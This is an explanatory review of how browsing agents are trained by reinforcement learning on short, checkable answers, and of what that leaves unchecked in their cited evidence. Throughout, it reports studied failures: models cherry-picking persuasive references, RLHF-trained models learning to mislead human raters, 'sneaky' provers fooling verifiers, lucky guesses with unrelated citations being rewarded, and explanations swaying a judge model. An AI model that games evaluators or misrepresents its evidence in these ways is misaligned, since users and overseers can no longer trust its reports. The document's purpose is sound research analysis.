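# Training browsing agents on short, checkable answers, and what this leaves unchecked about their evidence

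## How browsing agents came to be trained on short, checkable answers

A browsing agent is a language model that searches the web and reads pages over many steps before it answers a question. One example is OpenAI's deep research, a ChatGPT feature that works on a request for up to half an hour and returns a report with citations. Since 2025, many developers have trained such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. The task is usually a question with one brief answer (a name, a date, a number) that is hard to find and easy to check. A grader compares the agent's answer with a stored correct one, the reference answer, and the reward usually depends only on this comparison. Researchers call this kind of reward an outcome reward.

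Earlier web-reading models were trained with human raters, who compared two cited answers and picked the better one, so a model could earn reward by being convincing. Newer training replaces the rater with a check of the model's short answer against a stored one, so the model gains nothing from persuasion. But raters who read the citations also give the model some incentive to cite good evidence, and this check removes that incentive too. How agents trained this way find, choose and present their evidence is therefore an open question, which researchers have begun to test.

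### What an agent does in one attempt

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. Many agents follow a scheme called ReAct, in which the model writes a thought, takes an action, receives an observation, and starts again. *WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a trajectory as a sequence of triples $(\tau_k, a_k, o_k)$, the thought, action and observation of round $k$. The last round has no observation, because its action is the final answer.

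Their agent, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, can run for up to a hundred rounds. Its search tool returns ten results per query, each with a title, a snippet and a URL. Its visit tool takes a URL and a goal, and a separate model reads the page and returns a summary fitted to that goal. The agent therefore mostly works from summaries, and when such an agent cites a page, it may have seen only a summary of it. It can also search Google Scholar and run Python code.

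One trajectory that Li and colleagues publish has 29 steps. The question comes from BrowseComp, a set of deliberately hard search questions that OpenAI released in April 2025. The agent had to name a company from clues that included a few customers who supplied most of the revenue, a class action by a former employee, incorporation in Delaware and a founder who changed jobs within the firm. Its first searches, for a class action settlement of about 1.5 million dollars, brought up McDonald's and FedEx. It then searched for phrases likely to appear in a press release about the founder's new job and found two press releases about one company. It spent the remaining steps checking the other clues against that company. Its final response cites sources for the key facts, but the reference answer is only the company's name.

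### Training on human judgments of cited answers

Four years earlier, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, had given OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only browser. The model could send a query to Bing, follow a link, scroll, or find a phrase on a page. It could also quote an extract, which the browser saved with the page's title and domain. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved extracts.

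Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A question such as why some words count as rude has no single stored answer to check against, so the team relied on people. It collected about 6,000 demonstrations, in which people answered questions using the same browser, and about 21,500 human comparisons of pairs of model answers. The team told raters to look for relevance, coherence and support from trustworthy references. Raters could also record finer judgments, but only their overall verdict (better, worse or equally good) went into training.

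From roughly 16,000 of these comparisons the team trained a reward model, a second model that takes a question and a cited answer and gives out a single number. The difference between two answers' numbers predicts which one a rater would prefer:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A one-point lead in score means that raters would prefer the answer about 73% of the time. The team optimised against this score in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other, simpler method was to sample up to 64 answers and keep the one with the highest score. Raters preferred the sampling method's answers 68% of the time when comparing them with those of a model that had only imitated demonstrations. The figure for reinforcement learning was 58%, so the best WebGPT model did not use it. Raters preferred that model's answers to those of the human demonstrators in 56%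 of comparisons.

The references were included to help raters, who would otherwise have had to research every topic from scratch. Judging whether a source supports a claim is far easier than judging whether the claim is true. But the model chose the sources, and Nakano and colleagues noted that the procedure gave models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even where those references gave an unfair picture of the evidence. They expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions.

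"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" offers little direct evidence for this warning. It reports early signs, chiefly that WebGPT tended to accept whatever assumptions a question contained. It also includes one hand-picked failure, in which the model, asked about dreams and wishes, answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The warning rests mainly on a sound argument about the structure of the reward. If the score depends on what a rater thinks after reading extracts that the model selected, then selecting persuasive extracts raises the score. The paper suggests debate as a remedy, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim.

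A few months later, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind set a stricter requirement for citations in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Their system, GopherCite, used a language model with 280 billion parameters. It passed the question to Google Search, and the model read the resulting documents but did not browse itself. Each answer came with a supporting quote, and the system constrained the model's output so that the quote had to appear word for word in the document.

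Raters then decided whether the answer was a plausible reply, whether the quote supported it, and which of two answers they preferred. A quote counted as support only if it was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. The team trained its reward model on 33,242 rated pairs. The model received the quote without the surrounding page, because the team wanted it to have the same information as a human reader. This choice is reasonable, but it means that a sentence with a different meaning in context could still score well.

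Raters found the best GopherCite answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on a filtered set of factual questions, and 67% of the time on questions from ELI5. When the system answered "I don't know" to questions where the reward model's score fell below a threshold, it attempted about 70% of the questions, and the figures rose to around 90% and 80%. But the quotes did not improve truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Menick and colleagues explain in their abstract that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". They also found that the model could pick misleading evidence from authoritative sources, and they too pointed to debate as a possible fix.

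Both teams included a human judgment of the evidence in the reward, and both knew that a model could game that judgment.

### BrowseComp and the turn to reference answers

OpenAI had trained its reasoning models with reinforcement learning on math and science problems, where a program can often check the final answer. Isa Fulford, one of the leaders of deep research, explained in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future* that the success of this training led her team to try the same methods on browsing. Her colleague Josh Tobin said in the same interview that "you get what you optimize for". OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks had taught the model to plan a multi-step search and to backtrack when it hit a dead end.

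BrowseComp followed two months later and gave this kind of task its standard form. Human trainers wrote its 1,266 questions backwards, starting with a fact and building a question that made it "hard to find but easy to verify", an aim quoted in InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*. They usually did this by combining several characteristics that each fit many things. One public example, which Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* reproduces on its leaderboard, asks for a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, owes part of his backstory to selfless ascetics, is known for his humour, and had a television show between the 1960s and the 1980s with fewer than fifty episodes. No single clue narrows the search much, but someone who already has the right name can check it against all the clues quickly.

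The trainers had to make sure the questions were hard. By InfoQ's account, they confirmed that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), OpenAI's o1 and an early version of deep research all failed to answer them. They ran five different Google searches and checked that the answer was not on the first page of results for any of them. They also aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes. Each answer had to be short, indisputable and stable over time.

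"Easy to verify" means two things here. A person with a candidate answer verifies it by checking each clue on the web, whereas a grader with a reference answer compares two strings without checking any clues. Both take much less work than the search, and training uses the string comparison.

Writing a question backwards from a known answer guarantees that this answer fits the clues, but other answers may fit too. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) counted how often this happened when they built *BrowseComp-ZH*, a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp. Their ten annotators, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, wrote 480 questions that had survived searches on Baidu, Bing and Google. Other annotators solved 76 of these within ten minutes, which left 404. The team then ran several strong AI systems on the remaining questions and checked by hand the answers that differed from the reference. In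 115 cases, more than a quarter of the set, a different answer also met every condition. The team removed these questions but does not claim that the remaining 289 all have unique answers. When a question with two valid answers is used in training, the agent is penalized for finding the one that isn't the reference.

Models can sometimes recall answers that are hard to find on the web. On BrowseComp-ZH, o1 scored 29.1% without web access, using only what it retained from training, which researchers call parametric memory. Deep research, with web access, scored 42.9%. On the original BrowseComp, o1 scored 9.9% without browsing, according to Steel.dev's list, while GPT-4o scored 1.9% with browsing. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the agent found it on a page.

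Scores have climbed quickly. Deep research solved 51.5% of BrowseComp when the benchmark came out. On 28 May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Steel.dev's leaderboard with 90.1%, a figure taken from OpenAI's own announcement of the model. Entries are only roughly comparable because developers supply different tools and run different numbers of agents at once. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scored 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% with several agents.

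High scores on BrowseComp also do not necessarily carry over to similar questions elsewhere. *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 questions of the same style about Korean subjects. GPT-5.5 answered 45.67% of them correctly, compared with a reported 84.4% on the original benchmark. However, the study limited each agent to ten searches per question, which may explain part of the gap.

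### Making the training questions

BrowseComp is a small test set. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *WebDancer*, counted the questions in the hard web benchmarks of the time (466 in GAIA, 680 in WebWalkerQA, 1,266 in BrowseComp) and judged them too few to train on. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) nevertheless used 60 BrowseComp questions for development and another 60 for validation. It used only 120 partly because a full run is expensive for academic laboratories.

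Li and colleagues trained their agent directly on the BrowseComp test questions, and it did substantially worse than when trained on their own machine-made questions, even though training on the test usually raises a model's score. They guess that human-written questions are noisier, and that there were too few of them to form a pattern regular enough to learn from. They mention the experiment only in passing and give no figures, so it is better to treat it as a practitioner's observation than as a measured effect. It still helps explain why developers turned to synthetic questions, which a program can produce by the thousand.

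The raw material is often a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities (people, places, works, organisations) and whose links are relations such as "born in" or "designed by". Li and colleagues build theirs from the web by starting with a seed entity and using search tools to find related ones. They keep the queries and web addresses that led to each entity. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing graph, Wikidata5M, and matches its entities to passages from Wikipedia.

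In an invented example, the graph contains a composer, Marten Oskov. One link leads from him to his opera *The Salt Road*, another from the opera to the Brannick Theatre, where it premiered, and a third from the theatre to its architect, Ilse Dorrance. A fourth leads from Dorrance back to Oskov, because she designed his gravestone.

A program now takes a random walk along the links, starting at Oskov. After three steps it has the chain Oskov, *The Salt Road*, Brannick Theatre, Dorrance. Qian and colleagues write such a chain as $(e_0, r_1, e_1, \dots, r_h, e_h)$, with entities $e$, relations $r$, and the last entity as the answer. They discard many chains. A chain may not revisit an entity, and each relation must lead to one target, or nearly one. For example, "had its premiere at" passes, but "performed at" would fail if the opera had toured. Every entity needs a Wikipedia passage, and a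 passage about the first entity must mention the second, so that a searcher has a place to start.

Li and colleagues also use random walks, but they collect small networks instead of single chains, and they welcome loops such as the one the gravestone closes. They object that methods that start from an easy question and extend it outward produce only tree-shaped problems, whereas real facts are connected in more complicated ways.

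The program then fixes the answer, here the string "Ilse Dorrance". A language model turns the chain into a question: who designed the theatre where Marten Oskov's opera *The Salt Road* had its premiere? An agent could solve that in two searches. So the next step hides the names, which researchers call obfuscation. The model replaces particular names, dates and values with vaguer descriptions, and the result might read as follows:

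> A composer who had trained as a ship's carpenter wrote an opera that premiered in the 1920s in a theatre that later became a cinema. The theatre's architect also designed the composer's gravestone. Who was the architect?

Wu and colleagues get a similar result with a different method. They take a simple question, pick an entity in it, and search for information about that entity. A language model then replaces the entity's name with a small puzzle built from the search results, leaving the answer unchanged. They then repeat the process. In the example, *The Salt Road* might be replaced first and Oskov second. The number of rewrites roughly controls how many steps a solver will need.

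The last step is filtering by difficulty. Lee and colleagues describe a particularly clear procedure, which they used to write 100 extra benchmark questions by machine. It has three tests:

1. An agent searches for the answer with several queries. If "Ilse Dorrance" appears among the results, perhaps because of a local history page about the gravestone, the question is too easy and goes back for rewriting.
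2. A solver receives the source page along with the question and has to recover the answer. A theatre with two architects would fail here.
3. Two search-equipped models attempt the question without the page, and the question survives only if both fail.

Of 268 candidates, 100 survived. Most of the rejected questions had an answer that came straight up in a search.

The third test, like every filter that judges a question's difficulty by whether some model fails it, can accept questions that don't require all the evidence in the chain, since a model can get those wrong too. Qian and colleagues looked for this problem in Dr. Zero, an earlier system in which one model writes questions and is rewarded more when a second model struggles to answer them. They reproduced the system with two base models and examined the questions it labelled as needing several linked facts. The question-writing model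 had produced more than 80% of these without searching, and for most of them the answer was already in the passage it had started from.

Their alternative is to reward the question writer according to how much the full evidence helps. Let $L(x)$ be the average log-probability per token that a fixed model assigns to the correct answer when it has the question and some background text $x$. The gain is

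$$\text{gain} = L(\text{chain}) - \max_{s \in S} L(s)$$

where "chain" stands for all the passages in the chain together and $S$ is a set of shortcuts: no text at all, the starting passage alone, the results of one search, and each passage on its own. Only a positive gain earns credit. If the passage about Dorrance, which happens to mention the gravestone, makes her name as likely as the whole chain does, the question is worth nothing. On standard tests that require several linked facts, agents trained on such questions beat Dr. Zero's by between 1.7 and 9.5 percentage points on average, depending on the base model.

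All of this effort goes into the questions. An agent takes a shortcut when it reaches the right answer but skips some of the question's conditions or the evidence for them. The effort makes shortcuts rarer, but it doesn't check whether an agent took one. Qian and colleagues still reward the agent that answers the questions only for a correct answer.

### From a score to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning is seldom the first stage of training, because a model that almost never finds an answer almost never earns a reward to learn from. Developers therefore first train the model to imitate example trajectories, which a stronger model usually supplies. Wu and colleagues keep only examples that reach the right answer, then discard those that are repetitive, irrelevant to the goal or poorly reasoned. Their agent therefore starts from trajectories that a person or a model has checked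 for more than the outcome. Li and colleagues' agent scored 24.4% on BrowseComp after the imitation stage and 35.3% after reinforcement learning.

The reinforcement learning stage requires a way to decide whether an answer is right. The simplest method is exact match, in which a program gives 1 if the agent's answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Qian and colleagues define their reward this way. Exact match takes little computation, but it would mark "I. Dorrance" as wrong if the reference answer wrote the same name differently. Wu and colleagues consider rule-based matching unreliable even for answers this brief, and use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output.

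The grading instructions for BrowseComp, which Zhou and colleagues adopt and reprint, limit the judge to comparing answers. The agent's response has three parts: an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. The judge receives the whole response, along with the question and the reference answer. It must extract the exact answer, make no attempt to solve the problem, and "focus only on whether the answers match", so the explanation has no bearing on the verdict. If the response contains no exact answer, the judge records "None", which matches nothing. An agent that abstains because the evidence is insufficient therefore earns the same as one that guesses wrong.

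Wu and colleagues add a small reward for correct formatting:

$$R = 0.1 \times \text{score}_{\text{format}} + 0.9 \times \text{score}_{\text{answer}}$$

Each score is either 0 or 1. The format score depends only on whether the output follows the prescribed layout and the tool calls are valid, not on the evidence.

The reward still has to alter the model, and the most common recipe is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, or a variant of it. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same question. Each attempt's reward $R_i$ becomes an advantage, a measure of how far the attempt lies above or below its group:

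$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Say that the agent tries the Dorrance question eight times under a reward of 0 or 1, and succeeds twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Had six of the eight succeeded, the correct attempts would get only +0.58 and the two failures −1.73. A rare success counts for a lot, and so does a rare failure. (Wu and colleagues' weights make no difference here as long as all eight attempts are properly formatted, because the division by the standard deviation cancels them.)

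If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Wu and colleagues, who use a GRPO variant called DAPO, drop such questions from training. This also helps with synthetic questions, which sometimes have a wrong reference answer. If no attempt matches the wrong answer, the question is dropped without anyone having to find the error.

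Li and colleagues skip the division and only subtract the group's mean from $R_i$, which gives +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure when there are two successes. They also exclude some failed attempts from the calculation, such as those that ran out of space before reaching an answer. When they included all the failures, training became unstable and the agent could eventually stop following the required output format.

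Training then adjusts the model to increase

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\Big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the sequence of tokens the model wrote in attempt $i$, excluding what the web tools returned. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that made the attempt. Training raises this ratio when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative, and clipping keeps each update small.

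The most important detail for evidence is that the advantage, $A_i$, has no subscript $t$. Every token in a successful attempt therefore receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the query that found the theatre, a wasted query about shipyards, or a sentence in the explanation that cites the wrong page. Only experiments can show how this affects citations over a long training run.

### What OpenAI disclosed about deep research

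Deep research, the product that made browsing agents popular, was trained on more than short, checkable answers. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the training data ranged from tasks with reference answers, which a program can grade, to more open-ended tasks with rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for scoring a response. A model that reasons step by step before giving its verdict graded both kinds.

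A rubric can include criteria about sources, and later researchers have built rewards that do so explicitly. OpenAI has not made public whether its rubrics did. In its account of the training data, the company gives no sample rubric and does not say what share of the tasks used one. Tobin told Sequoia Capital that the training aimed to produce a tidy report with citations to the original information. This suggests that the training gave citations some weight, but an interview is weak evidence of what the reward included. At launch, OpenAI warned that the product might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour and that it often failed to convey its uncertainty accurately.

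This limits what anyone can infer from the product. Good citations from deep research may be due to the rubrics, and the outcome reward is only one possible cause of bad ones. WebDancer and WebSailor-V2 score lower on BrowseComp, but their developers have published the training methods, so agents of this kind are better for studying how a reward for the answer alone affects the evidence.

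## What a reward for the final answer can and cannot see

Suppose that a response has two parts, an explanation with citations, $e$, and a short answer, $y$. Human raters read both before they say which of two responses is better, so a reward learned from their comparisons is a function of both, $r(e, y)$. An exact-match outcome reward is a function of the answer alone. If $y^*$ is the reference answer,

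$$R(e, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the answer $y$ stays the same but the explanation $e$ is replaced with another, $e'$. Under the learned reward, the model gains $r(e', y) - r(e, y)$, which is positive whenever raters tend to find the new explanation more convincing. If they trust a national newspaper more than a parish archive, the model gains by quoting the newspaper, even when the archive is the better source. Under the outcome reward, the gain is $R(e', y) - R(e, y) = 0$ for every pair of explanations, so the model has no incentive to persuade a rater through its wording or choice of quotes. This holds however capable the model is, which matters because WebGPT's developers expected cherry-picking to get worse as models improved.

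The same step also removes the incentive to present evidence fairly. Suppose the agent has answered "Ilse Dorrance" but has also found an old newspaper notice that credits the theatre to someone else. An explanation that mentions the notice and says why it is probably wrong again earns the same reward as one that leaves it out. A rater who opened the links might have given some credit for the fuller account.

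All of this holds only for a fixed answer. During the search, an agent that finds the theatre's building records will name the right architect more often than one that doesn't, so the outcome reward favours finding good evidence to the extent that it leads to right answers. The reward does not affect whether or how the response then reports that evidence.

### A test with the rater taken out of the reward

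*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing this argument directly, though its models did not browse. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that WebGPT used. One of the models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by picking one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes each to decide which option was right, with the passage in front of them.

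The team trained this model against two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' replies. A second model wrote Python programs, which ten students had ten minutes each to check. In a pilot study, the students had mostly written two or three simple tests per program, so the team imitated their checking by giving a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

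| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after training, but the models were hardly more accurate. Part of the change was in how the reading model handled evidence. It invented or cherry-picked quotes both before and after training, but before training raters often noticed that the quotes were irrelevant. One question was whether a story's rulers, the Belphins, were robots or an alien race. The untrained and trained models both wrongly answered that they were aliens and quoted the story in support. A rater rejected the untrained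 model's quotes as irrelevant but wrote that the trained model "provides the evidence needed".

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues replaced the reward that imitated human judgment with one for correctness alone and had people check the results on 160 questions. This time accuracy improved. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the number of wrong outputs that raters approved rose much less. The formal argument predicts these results.

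Raters checking programs became more confident and better calibrated, but raters checking the reading answers found the arguments "generally not convincing" and tended to choose "I'm not sure", which the study counted as not approving. This is probably because the program itself was the answer, so the tests covered everything the rater had to judge, whereas the reward in the reading task did not cover the argument. Raters were misled less often in the reading task because the arguments no longer convinced them, which does not mean the arguments had become more honest.

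The models were small and were given the relevant passage, so the size of these effects may not carry over to browsing agents. But the appendix experiment has become more relevant with time. Wen and colleagues described correctness labels as too expensive for training at scale because they usually require experts without a time limit. Question writers who start from a known answer already have the label, and training on correctness labels, which was unusual in 2024, is now the ordinary way to train a browsing agent.

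### Why the explanation changes anyway

Training changes explanations even if no explanation earns more reward than any other, because the explanation receives the same advantage as the rest of the attempt.

Take eight attempts at the question about the composer, his opera and the theatre's architect.

| Attempts | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Identified Oskov, *The Salt Road* and the Brannick Theatre, cited a page for every clue, answered "Ilse Dorrance" | 1 | +1 |
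| 3 and 4 | Found a page about an architect who designed a composer's gravestone, skipped the opera and the theatre, answered "Ilse Dorrance" | 1 | +1 |
| 5 to 8 | Answered with some other name | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = +1$ and each wrong one gets $-1$. If attempt 3 claims that Dorrance designed the theatre but cites the gravestone page, which never mentions a theatre, training still makes that sentence more likely, with the same advantage as the properly cited sentence in attempt 1. Attempt 5 may contain an accurate, well-sourced paragraph about Oskov's years as a ship's carpenter, but training makes that paragraph less likely because the final name was wrong.

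Over very many attempts, some of this cancels. For a given answer $y$, every explanation has the same expected advantage $A$, and the average push on the choice among explanations is

$$A \sum_e \pi(e \mid y)\, \nabla \log \pi(e \mid y) \;=\; A\, \nabla \sum_e \pi(e \mid y) \;=\; 0$$

where $\pi(e \mid y)$ is the probability that the model pairs explanation $e$ with answer $y$, and $\nabla$ is the direction of change in the model's parameters. The sum on the right is always 1, so it has no slope. (This ignores clipping.) On average, then, the reward doesn't push explanations in any direction of their own.

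The explanations can still change for two reasons. First, training uses eight attempts at a time, not all possible ones, so the updates cancel only roughly and the explanations can drift. Second, the same parameters produce the thoughts, the explanation and the answer. If hurried attempts succeed more often, training makes the model more hurried, and its explanations may become hurried too.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found such a side effect in mathematics. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for a correct final answer. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. A small penalty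 for moving away from the original model did not prevent this.

The team then gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. The contractors judged the original model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions. Accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a reader most needs to check the work.

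To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues added a much smaller model, the verifier, trained to predict whether a solution was correct. They told the large model to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They then trained the verifier on the sneaky solutions and repeated the process. After this training, people could check the helpful solutions as easily as the original model's, but the model kept only about half of the accuracy gain from rewarding correctness alone, a loss called the legibility tax. When the team rewarded only the verifier's score, the large model's accuracy could fall below 20%. This harmed accuracy much more than rewarding only correctness had harmed readability.

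The contractors read the text the model had used to reach its answer. A browsing agent does most of its working in thoughts and writes its explanation at the end, which probably helps, because the explanation could stay clear even if the thoughts became unreadable. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that separating the working from the explanation would reduce the legibility tax, and Kim and Lee (2026) have since built such a separation in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver purely for correctness, then train a second model, the translator, to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. Browsing agents also write a separate explanation, but an outcome reward doesn't train them to make it checkable in this way.

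### Five properties outside the reward

Two attempts that give the same answer earn the same reward, whatever else differs between them. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, illustrate this with four attempts that all answer "1945" and earn a reward of 1. One cites two independent sources. Another cites three pages that trace back to the same original source, or evidence root. In the other two, the agent found a page that contradicted the answer. It didn't mention the page in one attempt and cited it as support in the other.

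At least five properties of the evidence therefore lie outside the reward:

1. Citation support, meaning whether the cited page states or implies the claim attached to it.
2. Coverage of the question's conditions. The composer's carpentry, the date of the premiere and the theatre's later life as a cinema all need evidence, and an agent can name Dorrance without any of it.
3. Independence of sources. Three websites that copied one encyclopedia entry are one piece of evidence.
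4. Treatment of contrary evidence, such as the notice that credits another architect.
5. Whether the evidence actually led to the answer, or the agent settled on the answer first and looked for a citation afterwards.

A browsing agent's citations can look sound while its coverage is poor, as in a response printed in *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026). The agent had to name the body that took over a scenic road beside an international river in the early 1970s. The clues to the road began with a charity that raises money for three health organisations and led through a hospital, a former religious college, a city known for its stone buildings, and a bus depot.

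An agent trained on outcome rewards alone answered correctly with the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. Its explanation cited Wikipedia for the highway, the parkway and the transfer, but left out the charity, the hospital and the depot. Its last step of reasoning still considered Ottawa and St. Paul as possibilities for the city, which was Kingston, Ontario. It then concluded that citing the transfer was enough because that was the core of the question. The response earns the full reward because its final answer is correct.

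The fifth property is the hardest to check, because a citation can be accurate even if it played no part in the search. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, from BrowseComp, the question described a multilingual spy who had helped a journalist with research for a novel, and asked for the journalist's nationality. After 37 rounds the agent had not identified the spy. It went through some names, settled on the columnist David Ignatius, decided to answer "American" and cited a Wikipedia page that supports the statement that Ignatius is American. The reference answer was "Australian", but the same response would have passed if the journalist had been American.

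An agent that already knows an answer from parametric memory can search for that answer and cite the page that comes up. A reader of the trajectory may not be able to tell whether the page affected the answer, because that depends on what the agent would have answered without it.

Zhao and colleagues give a good reason to think that even a cleverer check on the answer couldn't recover any of these properties. They treat grounding as a relation between an answer, its citations and the pages the agent retrieved, so the same sentence can be well grounded in one set of pages and unsupported in another. A check that uses only the sentence would give the same result in both cases.

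How often a correct answer comes from faulty steps varies with how closely the answer depends on those steps. The first careful measurements came from mathematics. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind on grade-school problems. They trained it on outcomes by sampling 96 solutions per problem, keeping those with the right final number, and having the model imitate them. They trained it on the process with solutions written by people, or with a reward model that had learned from human labels on individual steps. Annotators then checked 200 correct answers from each of ten systems and counted how many had at least one wrong step.

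| Starting point and training | How the system chose its final solution | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt, then training on final answers | Majority vote | 19.8% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt, then training on final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions, then training on final answers | Majority vote | 12.1% |
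| Imitation of human solutions, then training on final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 3.7% |
| Imitation of human solutions, then training on step labels | Step-trained reward model | 3.8% |

In their summary, Uesato and colleagues report an error rate of 12.4% for training on final answers and 3.8% for the process-based method. In their full results, however, a model that first imitated human solutions and was then trained on final answers alone did as well as the process-based one, provided that a reward model picked the solution. Much of the gap could therefore come from the starting point. The estimates are also noisy, since the 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both annotators had to find an error and rises to 22.8% if one was enough.

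That result is mildly encouraging for browsing agents, since most of them also begin by imitating good trajectories. But arithmetic is a favourable case, because a wrong step in a word problem usually produces a wrong number, so checking the number indirectly checks the steps. Uesato and colleagues even found that a reward model trained only on final answers made predictions that were closer to human labels on the steps than to the final-answer labels it was trained on, though they cautioned that this might be specific to the dataset. In a browsing question, a wrong step is much less likely to produce a wrong answer. An agent can be wrong about the city, or never consider the opera, and still give the right name.

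OpenAI's browsing team borrowed outcome-based training from mathematics, where a right answer is good evidence that the steps were sound. In browsing, it can be very weak evidence of that.

### Pressures from context limits and cheap guesses

So far the outcome reward has looked neutral about evidence. In practice two features of the training can push against it.

The first is the limit on length. In Zhang and colleagues' training, an attempt could use at most 64,000 tokens, and exceeding the limit on tokens or tool calls earned a reward of 0. Checking every clue takes more tokens and tool calls than checking a few. In the earlier example of eight attempts, suppose that three of the four failures were thorough searches that hit a limit before reaching an answer, and the fourth was a shortcut that led to the wrong architect. Thorough searches then succeeded in two cases out of five, with an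 average advantage of −0.2, while shortcuts succeeded in two out of three, with an average of +0.33. Training would therefore favour shortcuts, even though none of the thorough searches gave a wrong answer.

This pressure depends on how the developer treats unfinished attempts. WebSailor-V2 leaves some of them out of the calculation. If all three unfinished attempts were left out here, four of the remaining five would be correct, giving a mean reward of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Thorough searches would then have an average advantage of +0.5 and shortcuts −0.33, so training would push the model toward thorough searches instead of shortcuts.

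The other pressure is to guess. Abstaining earns 0, while a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p$, so guessing is better whenever $p > 0$. A developer can reduce this pressure by choosing questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as an obscure architect's name, over those with fairly easy answers, such as nationalities, years and small numbers.

GRPO strongly reinforces lucky guesses on hard questions. Suppose that seven attempts at a question fail and the eighth guesses "American" and is right. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the lucky attempt has an advantage of about +2.65, compared with +1 for the fully researched attempts in the Dorrance example. Developers select questions that models usually fail, which makes lone successes more common. Many of these will come from persistence, and the large advantage is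 useful then. But GRPO reinforces a lucky guess just as strongly, along with whatever citation the agent attached to it.

### Where persuasion can still pay

The formal argument assumed that answers are graded by exact match. Many developers use a judge model instead, and it matters what that model receives as input. Zhao and colleagues describe an outcome check as taking only the answer and the reference answer. In Zhang and colleagues' training, as in BrowseComp's grading, the judge received the agent's whole response but was told to consider only whether the answers match.

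If the judge follows these instructions perfectly, the reward still depends only on $y$ and the argument holds. But if the explanation sometimes affects the verdict, the reward also depends on $e$, and training can reinforce explanations that sway the judge. The obvious case is a borderline match. Suppose the agent answers "Dorrance & Hale" when the reference is "Ilse Dorrance", and explains that the firm was Dorrance's own practice and Hale only kept the accounts. A lenient judge might accept this answer whether or not Hale was the bookkeeper.

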